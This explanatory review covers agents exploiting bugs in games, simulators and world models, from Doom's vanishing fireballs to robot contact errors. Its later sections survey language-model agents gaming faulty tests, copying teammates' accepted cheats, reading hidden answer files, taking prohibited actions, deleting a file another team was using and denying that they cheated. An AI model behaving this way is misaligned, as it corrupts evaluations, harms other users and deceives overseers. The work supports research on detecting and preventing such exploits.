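Game companies would like agents to find bugs before players do. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, examined 1,349 bugs from four commercial games and wrote four automatic checks to detect bugs. Their system trains a varied population of policies with an evolutionary algorithm and reinforcement learning. It rewards them for both winning and exploring, because some bugs appear only after a player completes difficult parts of the game, while others lie off the usual route. In tests on two commercial games, it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

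Three new bugs are useful to a developer, but they don't give a discovery rate, since nobody knows how many the system missed. Planting a known number of bugs solves this problem. The best figures come from Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*. They simulated four slowdowns in Ms. Pac-Man by marking four gates in the maze and counting an agent's first visit to each as a discovery. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, they marked two positions, one on each side of the starting point.

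The researchers compared an agent that received the normal game reward, one that also received 50 points for each discovery, and one that moved at random. They trained each learning agent ten times from scratch and then ran it for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of episodes, out of 1,000, in which each agent found the bugs.

| Bugs found in one episode | Reward for play and bugs | Reward for play only | Random moves |
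|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, at least one of four | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, all four | 879 | 25 | 1 |
| CartPole, at least one of two | 965 | 715 | 12 |
| CartPole, both | 102 | 5 | 0 |

Rewarding the Ms. Pac-Man agent for finding bugs made it 35 times as likely to find all four in an episode. A bug that raises the score also rewards the agent, so the first column is the better model for an exploit like the one in Q*bert. The standard deviation across the ten trained agents was only 106 episodes, and it would have been larger if any of them had never found all four bugs in an episode. All ten therefore learned to find them, so the 95% confidence interval for how often training succeeds is 69% to 100%, much narrower than the one for the pyramid glitch.

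The gates were easy to find, however. Agents that got no bonus for visiting them still passed through at least one in 70% of episodes, so an agent with the bonus must have first received it early in training. A bug that requires an enemy in exactly the right place may never give an agent a reward to learn from. CartPole is a milder example, because the player has to go to one side and then the other without dropping the pole, which is hard even for a person. The agents with the bonus did this in only 102 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 177, so some trained agents did it much more often than others.

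Tufano and colleagues also tried the method on real slowdowns in the racing game SuperTuxKart. The agent with the bonus found 173 slow spots, the random agent 90 and the ordinary driver 33. The random agent found more than the ordinary driver because it spent its time near the starting line and off the track, going over the same ground repeatedly. On their fast machine, a "slow" spot still ran at up to 218 frames per second, so the slowdowns were measurable, but a player would not notice them.

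An experiment at Electronic Arts comes closer to the exploits in the case reports. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for moving towards a goal and removed the collision surface from one wall, so that a player could walk through it. The agent got no reward for finding bugs, but the hole was a shortcut, and the agent learned to use it. A scripted tester missed the hole. In another test, the learning agent found all five places where the researchers had set up a player to get stuck.

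The learning algorithm also affects how many bugs an agent finds. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) reuses a maze from the Wuji experiments, with 400 positions and 25 planted bugs, and runs each algorithm ten times. Three versions of DQN found 88%, 92% and 98% fewer bugs than the reinforcement learning part of Wuji, which adjusts its policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. The DQN agents visited about 9% of the maze, while other agents that adjusted their policies directly visited about 45%. None of the newly trained agents reached the goal.

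An agent finds a bug in this maze by reaching a certain position and gets no reward for it, so the experiment measures how widely the agents explore rather than whether they learn to exploit bugs. It also shows that line coverage, a common measure of software testing, can be misleading, because every agent ran 96% of the program's lines, even the agents that saw less than a tenth of the maze.

Developers interviewed for *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) were unimpressed by studies that plant bugs. "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about," one said. The objection also applies to research on exploits, because people plant bugs they can think of, in places they expect an agent to reach, and nobody had thought of the blinking pyramid. The rate at which agents find planted bugs therefore probably overstates how often they would find obscure ones. Work on commercial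 games continues with other kinds of agent, such as the language-model tester in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), which draws on the game's documents and a memory of its earlier attempts. The paper compares this tester with Wuji on 20 tasks in two online games.

Some faults are easier to find without an agent. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) planted 15 faults in physics simulators and searched for them with equations that correct motion must satisfy. For a joint at angle θ, cos²θ + sin²θ must equal 1, and a swinging arm without friction or a motor must keep its total energy. Their program records the simulated motion and reports which equation fails. With noise-free observations, it identified the violated equation for all 15 faults and raised no false alarms.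 For the seven faults caused by a single wrong value, such as a mass, it also found which value was wrong.

They then compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 reinforcement learning environments. They found no sign that the simulated physics had changed, but they did find a real fault in Reacher, a robot-arm task whose observations include an out-of-date calculation of the arm's position. The method works only where somebody knows which equations should hold, so it can't be used on Q*bert, whose rules exist only as program code.

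## Transfer tests outside the training simulator

Running a trained policy outside its training simulator can expose an exploit even when nobody knows which equations the simulator should obey. If the policy's score depends on an error in the training simulator, it should score lower in an environment without that error. For example, a simulated four-legged robot moved forward by jittering its feet, but this failed on the real robot.

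A policy can fail to transfer even if it didn't exploit a fault in the simulator, because noisier sensors, slower motors or a more slippery floor in the new environment can each make it fail. A policy that does exploit a fault can still transfer successfully if both environments contain that fault. The Q*bert glitch, for example, also works on a real console.

When a trained policy performs worse outside its simulator, researchers can test a second policy that never trained in the simulator, such as a hand-written one, in both environments. If the second policy's performance drops about as much, ordinary differences between the environments probably explain the drop.

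### Fireballs in a learned copy of Doom

The cleanest experiment replaced a game with a neural network's imitation of it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a level of Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. A learned imitation like this is called a world model. Its errors are wrong predictions rather than programming mistakes, but they have the same effect on an agent in training. The intended game is also available for comparison, which is rarely true of an old cartridge. The experiment had five steps:

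1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 episodes of Doom while a program recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each screen into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers, the action and its own memory of the episode.
4. An evolution strategy trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible inside these predictions.
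5. The finished controller played the real game.

In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Movement doesn't have these effects in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the second network's memory as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal state. The search could therefore find movements that steered this memory towards predictions without fireballs. The policy was very small, so this kind of exploit doesn't require a large network.

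To discourage the trick, the researchers made the learned game more random using a setting called the temperature, τ. The table shows the average number of steps survived and the spread between games. The Doom scores come from 100 games per setting.

| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
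| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did no better in Doom itself than a player moving at random, who survives about 210 steps. The controller that did best in Doom had scored less than half as much as those two in the learned game.

The temperature, τ, works because the second network predicts several possible continuations, each with a probability. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and then draws one continuation. A low τ makes the most likely continuation almost certain, while a high τ gives the unlikely ones a better chance. Suppose a certain movement lowers the predicted chance of a fireball to 1% each time a monster could fire. At τ = 0.5, the chance becomes about 0.01%, and the agent has only a 1% risk of facing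 any fireball in 100 such moments. At τ = 1.3, the chance becomes 2.8% and the risk over 100 moments rises to 94%, so the agent has to learn to dodge.

Randomness therefore makes the trick unreliable but doesn't remove the error behind it. At τ = 1.30, it also made the learned game so hard that the controller trained there did worse in Doom than the one trained at 1.15, although its results varied less.

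The first row of the table has a different explanation. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at τ = 0.1 the monsters never fire, because the learned model never samples the less likely continuation in which a fireball forms. Any policy would survive there, so the controller had no need to exploit anything. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the two failures separately. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. A model is trivial if all policies score the same in it, which is close to the case for the learned game at τ = 0.1.

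Dharna and colleagues retell the experiment as a case of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs that Ha and Schmidhuber saw when they watched the agent fit that reading, but the scores alone can't establish it. Running the random player inside the learned game at each temperature would help test it. If the random player also survived to the time limit, the monsters weren't firing at the player. If it died quickly while the trained controller survived, the controller's actions must have helped it there, and its low score in Doom would suggest an exploit.

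### Locating the cause of a failed transfer

Watching an agent play can reveal a difference such as fireballs, but many differences between two environments are harder to see or don't matter. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with the Atari game Pong in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*. Their agent scored a perfect 21 in the ordinary game and 15 in a version where the screen sometimes went black. It lost points because it couldn't see the ball, not because it had relied on an exploit. The screen went black 15 times in about 1,860 steps, but only two of the blackouts caused the lost points, and one of those came more than 50 steps before it affected the score.

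The method replays the failed episode but replaces part of it with what the training simulator would have produced. If the score recovers, that part contained a cause of the failure. The program divides the episode in half, discards any half that makes no difference, and keeps dividing the rest. For the Pong episode, 11 rounds narrow the search to single steps.

Applied to Doom, such a method should identify moments when a monster in the real game fires but its counterpart in the learned model would not have. To find out whether the agent's own movements had suppressed the fireball in the model, one would also have to check whether the trained policy reaches such moments more often than an untrained one.

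### Newer world models

Recent world models can generate video of a robot arm at work, and researchers train robot policies inside them because practice on real arms is slow. In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model predicts the next images, and a separate network uses them to estimate whether the robot has completed the task. As training continued, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of the same tasks, lagged behind.

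Exploitation would produce that divergence, but so could ordinary prediction error. As the policy changes, it reaches situations missing from the recordings, where the predictions are poor whether or not the errors help the policy. The judging network can also make mistakes, which are faults in the reward. The Doom experiment avoided these by using survival time as the reward.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to pause training, collect new episodes with the improved policy, and retrain the world model on them. They compared this with collecting more episodes from the starting policy. On two groups of tasks, the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. Training in the world model raised this to 77.5% with 2,500 episodes from the starting policy, and to 82.5% with 1,500 of those and 1,000 from the improved policy. The remedy removes errors only where the current policy goes, and further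 training can lead the policy to new errors.

*WoVR* also began some practice episodes shortly before the difficult part of a task, so that fewer prediction errors could accumulate. Without this, success fell to 79.7%. On a real Franka arm, the full method raised average success on three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, so training in an imperfect model can still produce skills that transfer. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (2026), warns that overly random exploration by the policy makes prediction errors worse. In Doom, by contrast, the randomness was added to the predicted game rather than to the agent's movements.

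Robot world models also tend to predict success for movements that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran them to see which ones failed. After ordinary fine-tuning, a world model predicted success for 80% of 484 failures. Training on verified failures, along with altered movements that still worked, reduced this to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. But in the run they report in most detail, the share of successes that the model mistook for failures rose from 31% to 38%.

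Two other studies find the largest errors where policies perform badly. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that some world models overestimate success most for weaker policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model often showed a failed grasp as a completed one. The paper's training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. None of these three tests involved training a policy to seek out the errors. But a policy trained in a model that shows failed grasps as completed would earn reward for them, so training would do little to improve its grasp. The policy would not need to discover anything as elaborate as the fireball trick.

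People may be able to correct some of a world model's errors just by looking at its predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) adjusts a world model using judgements about which of two predicted sequences is more realistic. The judgements are about realism because someone asked which sequence better solves a maze might prefer the one that passes through a wall. With 1,600 comparisons, concentrated where the model was most uncertain, the model's accuracy in predicting single moves rose from 84–88% to 94–97% across four maze sizes.

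Better predictions don't guarantee a better policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* fine-tuned 18 copies of a published world model on new physics data. All 18 predicted motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed in a conventional simulator, where the original's policies walked. The audit also trained other simulators on a published recording that contains no falls, so they had no examples of what a fall looks like. A policy may never fall in such a simulator only because the simulator doesn't reproduce falls, just as the Doom player survived because the monsters never fired.

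#### Where transfer works

Transfer can succeed on much harder tasks than dodging fireballs. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained inside a world model of the building and survival game Minecraft, without playing the game itself. The world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In 1,000 test episodes of one hour each in the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent that was built on a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe 11% of the time.

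Several design choices probably limited exploitation. A penalty kept the policy close to one that imitates people, so it stayed mostly in situations where the world model had data. This discourages exploits that require unusual behaviour, but offers less protection against those that look like ordinary play. The algorithm also considered only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an absurdly high predicted reward had no extra influence. Finally, to avoid optimistic predictions, the researchers trained the world model's predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings, without the extra share of successful ones they used elsewhere.

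Another safeguard is to use only short-range predictions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that predicts only a short way ahead and, like the cartwheeling cheetah's planner, replans after every action. On a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little across three random seeds. The paper suggests the short horizon as a likely reason, but cautions that models of other tasks may be less accurate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a planner uses a wrong prediction to choose an immediate action, whereas training inside a model passes the error on to the policy.

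In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) correct the world model with recordings of a real robot's attempts, including failures. Success on real robots rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and they attribute 11.6 of those points to training on the model's predicted episodes. Much of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the procedure.

### Robots and faulty contact

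The jittering feet are a rare case in which researchers traced a real robot's failure to simulated contact forces that a policy had exploited. Lupu and colleagues' new contact settings removed the error, at least for the motions they tried. When an error is inherent in simulating contact quickly, however, researchers can only reduce it.

#### Penalizing overlap

Assembly tasks depend on contact more than walking does. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated arm to put pegs into holes with about half a millimetre of clearance. Fast simulation inevitably lets the parts overlap a little, and an agent might learn to push a peg partly through the wall of the hole. They measured the deepest overlap d in each episode and used it in two ways. A filter discarded the episode from training if d exceeded 1 millimetre. A weight multiplied the episode's return by

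w = 1 − tanh(d/ε)

where ε is a fixed distance. With no overlap the return keeps its full value, and with an overlap of ε it keeps about 24%. As long as returns are positive, an episode with overlapping parts is therefore worth less to the agent. The engine still allows the overlap, so this remedy makes using the error costly without removing it.

In simulated tests with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed, policies trained with both the filter and the weight succeeded 84.9–87.6% of the time, depending on how much overlap the researchers tolerated when counting successes. Policies trained with only one of the two, or neither, stayed below 40%. Using both clearly helped the agents learn, perhaps by keeping misleading episodes out of training, but the experiment doesn't show that it stopped an effective exploit. If pushing through the wall had been an easy way to win, the policies trained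 with neither should have scored well when every success counted, however deep the overlap, but they still stayed below 40%.

The complete system also worked on a real arm, with success rates of 83–99% over 600 trials. Tang and colleagues tested the overlap penalty separately only in simulation, so these trials don't show how much the penalty contributed to transfer.

#### Randomizing the physics

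Domain randomization is a more common remedy. The program changes friction, masses, motor strength or other properties from one training episode to the next, so that the policy can't depend on exact values. It leaves the simulator's errors in place but can make an exploit unreliable. Whether training then abandons the exploit depends on the payoffs. Suppose the exploit earns E when it works and F when it fails, while ordinary behaviour always earns N, with F below N and N below E. The exploit still has the higher expected return if the share of episodes in which it works is greater than

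p = (N − F) / (E − F)

Suppose the exploit earns E = 50 when it works and F = 0 when it fails, while ordinary behaviour earns N = 10. The exploit then has to work in 20% of episodes to match ordinary behaviour. If it needs friction within 10% of the usual value, and training varies friction evenly by up to 50% either way, it works in exactly 20% of episodes and the two tie. With a narrower range, the exploit would earn more on average. A policy that can sense the friction can use the exploit when it works and behave normally otherwise.

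*Point Bridge* (2026) notes that choosing the ranges often takes careful tuning and much human effort. Exploits remain worthwhile if there is too little variation, but too much can make the task too hard, as τ = 1.30 did in Doom. The Doom table also shows the effect of randomness on an exploit more clearly than a robot's success rate does, because a success rate rises with any improvement in robustness. Tang and colleagues varied the positions of the parts and added sensor noise, but left the physics fixed because they knew their robot's dynamics well.

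#### Using several simulators

Training a policy in several physics engines exposes it to different methods of computing contact, which changing the friction in one engine does not do. *PolySim* (2025) trained policies for a simulated humanoid and tested them in IsaacGym, an engine not used in their training. Policies trained in a single engine succeeded 4.3% or 14.3% of the time, depending on the engine, and those trained in both succeeded 40.0% of the time. The paper also reports better results from mixing engines than from randomizing physical parameters.

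This remedy also makes exploits unreliable, because an exploit that depends on one engine's contact errors works only in episodes that use that engine. If training uses two engines equally often, the exploit would work half the time. That is well over the 20% threshold in the example above, so training on average return would still favour the exploit. Rewarding the policy for its worst result across the engines would be stricter. Neither approach helps if the engines share a fault, or if the fault is in task code that the researchers copy from one engine to the other, like the movement rule behind box surfing.

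An easier option is to train in one engine and use another only as a check. This doesn't remove exploits, but it may reveal one before anyone risks damaging a robot. A policy that fails the check hasn't necessarily exploited a bug. Morgenstein (2026) points out in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that engines differ in their implementation, so a robot model tuned for one may not behave identically in another. The single-engine humanoids mostly failed in IsaacGym, but their success rates don't indicate that they had been exploiting errors. Running a simple hand-written controller, which doesn't rely on exploits, in both engines would give a rough idea of how much performance drops from the change of engine alone.

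### When training and use share the same software

All these tests need a second environment that lacks the error. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the cartwheeling-cheetah study, considers what happens without one in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that in robotics, the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the most extreme exploits from working. In digital settings such as banking, scheduling or email, the simulator can be the real thing, which he calls "sim=real", so an exploit that an agent learns there keeps working after deployment.

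Lambert adds that digital systems respond much faster than physical ones. This is a separate concern because it gives an agent more attempts in the same time, whether or not the training software matches the software in use. In practice, the two often don't match exactly. For example, a company might train an agent on a test copy of its booking system, with invented customers and no real payments. The live system would still have any faults in the shared program code, but not those in the test data.

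Researchers usually train and test Atari agents on the same game in the same emulator, so the Q*bert agent's million points counted in the final test just as they had in training. The closest thing to a transfer test would be to run the agent on the original arcade game. But that version looks different on the screen, so the agent would probably play it badly even if it had the same bug.

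## Language-model agents in games and other program-scored tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts by writing commands, code or messages. Companies train many of these models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score, such as programming problems with built-in tests. Unlike the agents in Q*bert and hide-and-seek, which started out acting randomly, these models learn from a huge amount of human writing before this training begins.

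Recent tests show that language-model agents also exploit faults, and some agents do so in more than half of their runs. In many of these tests, however, the fault is in the scoring program. When that program accepts a wrong answer, it miscomputes the reward, which did not happen when an agent scored a million points in Q*bert.

### Glitches in games

Dharna and colleagues recount two of the better-documented glitches, both involving agents that a pretrained model helped to train. In 2022, OpenAI researchers pretrained a Minecraft agent on online videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain a series of items. A glitch in the game's recipe menu could make an item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The item was useless and the game did not count it as crafted, but the reward program detected it and rewarded the agent for it.

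The agent learned to produce these phantom items, including a phantom crafting table, and so never had the real table it needed to make a pickaxe. A version pretrained only on the first few minutes of play, when people make their basic tools, did not learn to do this. The glitch was in the game, as in Q*bert, but the reward program was also at fault, because the game's own record of crafting was correct.

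In the other case, researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack, using a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature on the screen keep changing appearance, and waited until one next to it looked like the Oracle. Hallucination works this way by design, so the fault was in the check for success, which tested only the creature's appearance. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led their agent to rarer parts of the game.

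*CausalGame* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can work out cause and effect by experimenting in a game. Some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed, and the researchers traced this to their own software, which was leaking the name of the hidden scenario. One agent inferred from the name alone that conditions would change between the game's two stages. The researchers then masked the name. The leak was accidental, so it is better evidence than a planted bug that such faults occur in practice. It was in the software around the game, and an agent that used it to reach the right answer would have been scored correctly. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, which means that an agent solves a task using information the test was not supposed to provide.

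Roth and colleagues planted the same kind of fault in two-player games. One file exposed the opponent's private instructions, and the 12 models read it in 17.5% of sets on average. GLM-5.1 read it in 60% of sets, while five of the others never did. Another file let a player insert text into what the opponent saw, and the models used it in only 3.8% of sets.

Sometimes a language model also runs the game. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), one model had to guess a city from clues given by another. The model giving the clues was instructed never to reveal the city's name, but did so when the player asked. The same model also acted as the judge and failed to notice, so both the environment and the scoring were at fault. The rules of such a game are instructions that a model may fail to follow, so they can be broken even if the code is correct.

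A bug can also hinder an agent. In the original Pokémon games, a player has to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes this as a bug that a later version fixed. The developer who set up Google's Gemini to play the game told it about the bug so that it could continue.

### Wrong answers in the test file

In the largest of these experiments, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified. The paper counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. The fault was in the scoring, as if Q*bert gave points for cubes of the wrong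 colour.

Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, at first included only in the instructions for teams, that promised to accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

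From the second round on, agents could open a file of their teammates' code, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. Each figure in the table is based on 78 agents from that experiment.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
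|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The exploit spread because agents read each other's code. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so it could not spread through training, as it could in the Q*bert experiment. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, but the file also shows them how to pass the test, and both probably matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

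It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new tasks. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Roth and colleagues report that in ten-game runs of Wordle in which the models kept their memory, a model that had opened the file with the hidden answer nearly always did so again.

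### The effect of reinforcement learning

Vaid's experiments used models that were already trained, so they can't show whether training made those models more likely to exploit faults. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In every pair, the model exploited its tasks more often after reinforcement learning, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks, to about four times the original, and by 43% on the other tasks.

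This is fairly good evidence that training on automatic scores encourages the behaviour, even in tasks outside the training. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the untrained models had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything.

Their eight tasks have different kinds of fault:

- In two programming tasks, a test expects a wrong value, so the scoring is at fault.
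- In a data-entry task, one set of instructions is missing, and the scoring program accepts any invented answer in the right format.
- In a customer-service task, a model can raise its rating by not sending the rating link to angry customers. Nothing malfunctions, but the average rating is a poor measure of good service.
- In a sales task, a model that is short of its quota can record invalid sales, such as a colleague's. The total is a correct sum of entries that the tool should have refused.

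The sales task is the closest to Q*bert. The reported increases are averages over several tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of training on this kind of exploit.

### Rates across current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers newer models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates vary widely even among these three Google models, so language-model agents do not inevitably exploit their tasks at a high rate.

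The lowest rates come from very few incidents. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so a model that cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could therefore be chance, but both rates are far too low for chance to explain their distance from 62.8%.

Gray Swan's figure also combines three kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often each happened. Faisal lists them as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only some of these could resemble the Q*bert case. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. If the score measured free space, it was correct, but the task lacked a rule to protect files in use.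 An agent that tampers with the scorer, by contrast, makes the score wrong.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks with synthetic data. Seven agents used the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. A shortcut in such a task can be in the data or in the scoring, and this figure does not separate the two.

### Recognizing an exploit as unintended

Nothing in the Q*bert network's input or training referred to what the game's designers wanted, so the network could not represent the difference between a glitch and a good move. A language model usually gets the rules in words and has learned from text in which people discuss rules, bugs and cheating.

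Models' written reasoning shows that they can draw this distinction. In the Tower of Hanoi game that Roth and colleagues had altered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the illegal move as "a bug in the code" and wrote that it would use it to finish faster. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that Wordle would complete a short guess with the right letters, but ruled out using this because it "violates the game's rules". It then began looking into where the program stored the secret word. Roth and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often models recognize an exploit.

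Agents that recognize a result as invalid do not reliably refrain from submitting it. *BAITBENCH* reports that agents frequently submitted results they had recognized as invalid, and that prompts drawing attention to validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action outside the permitted scope as cheating, wherever the fault lay. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but allowed itself exceptions. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is not a dependable check either, because most would not admit it. Constantin (2026) reports this in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, along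 with the finding that all five models cheated.

Written reasoning can also leave out what determined an action, so experiments that change what the model is told are stronger evidence. In one experiment, Vaid added a note above a teammate's accepted cheat to tell agents that the test was known to be faulty. The note lowered the cheating rate from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Knowing about the fault therefore made agents less likely to cheat, but many still exploited it.

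By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in the same series of experiments where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Assuming the cases are independent, its rate of cheating in that situation is below about 4%, with 95% confidence. The result applies to only one kind of task, and the instructions gave the model a clear way to report the problem. The Q*bert agent could not have reported a bug, because it could only choose joystick actions.

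Unlike the Q*bert network, language-model agents can also be warned against cheating. In teams where one unlabelled cheat was visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the scoring program had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

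## Theory: why a maximizer uses a bug when its reward is correct

A warning can make a language model less likely to exploit a bug, but it would have no effect on an agent that only maximizes return. Such an agent's expected return depends on the reward rule and on how the software moves from one state to the next, and neither includes what the designers intended.

### One reward rule, two sets of dynamics

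Let P be the intended dynamics, so that P(s′ | s, a) is the intended probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let P′ be the dynamics the software implements. The reward rule R is the same in both. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under P and R, and J′(π) its expected return under P′ and R.

The designer wants the policy w with the highest J. Training takes place in the software, so if it succeeds completely, it finds the policy t with the highest J′. The designer's loss is J(w) − J(t), which splits into three parts:

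J(w) − J(t) = [J(w) − J′(w)] + [J′(w) − J′(t)] + [J′(t) − J(t)]

The middle part is never positive, because no policy beats t in the software. The other two each compare a single policy under two sets of dynamics, with the same reward rule, so both are zero when P and P′ are identical. Any loss therefore comes from the gap between P and P′. (If training stops short of the best policy, the middle part can be positive, and some of the loss is then an ordinary failure to learn.)

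The imaginary cube game is a numerical example of this. It has 20 cubes worth 25 points each, one of which is faulty and turns blank again. Suppose that going to colour any other cube means giving up two repeats of the trick. The agent's best policy is to step on and off the faulty cube a thousand times, for 25,000 points. In the intended game, the same moves would earn 25. A policy that colours every cube once earns 500 in either game. The three parts are therefore 0 (500 − 500), −24,500 (500 − 25,000) and 24,975 (25,000 − 25), which add up to a loss of 475 points.

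If the agent could make the detours without giving up any reward, it would colour the other 19 cubes as well. It would still exploit the bug, but it would also play the intended game perfectly, so the loss would be zero. By this measure, an exploit causes a loss only when it displaces intended play, as it did in Q*bert, where the agent never reached the second level.

For a robot, P is the physical world, and researchers can estimate J by running the policy on the real robot. For an old cartridge game, P is the game its programmers intended. Nobody can run that game, so researchers have to use judgement to decide what J(t) is and whether a particular score came from a bug.

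### Rewriting the bug as a reward error

One can also accept the faulty dynamics and treat the reward as the error. The simplest correction is to give no reward for transitions that the intended game cannot produce. This fails in the cube game because the impossible transition is the coloured cube turning blank, which earns nothing anyway. The agent earns its points a moment later by colouring a blank cube, which the intended rules allow. Box surfing has the same problem, since the seeker's ride is impossible in the intended game but seeing the hider at the end is legitimate.

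The new rule, R*, must therefore depend on what has already happened in the episode. It gives the same reward as R until the first impossible transition and zero for the rest of the episode. Under R*, stepping on and off the faulty cube earns 25 points, while the best policy earns 500 by colouring all 20 cubes and leaving the faulty one until last. Where rewards can be negative, R* must also include a penalty, because an agent that is losing at Tennis would otherwise gain by triggering any glitch that stopped the count.

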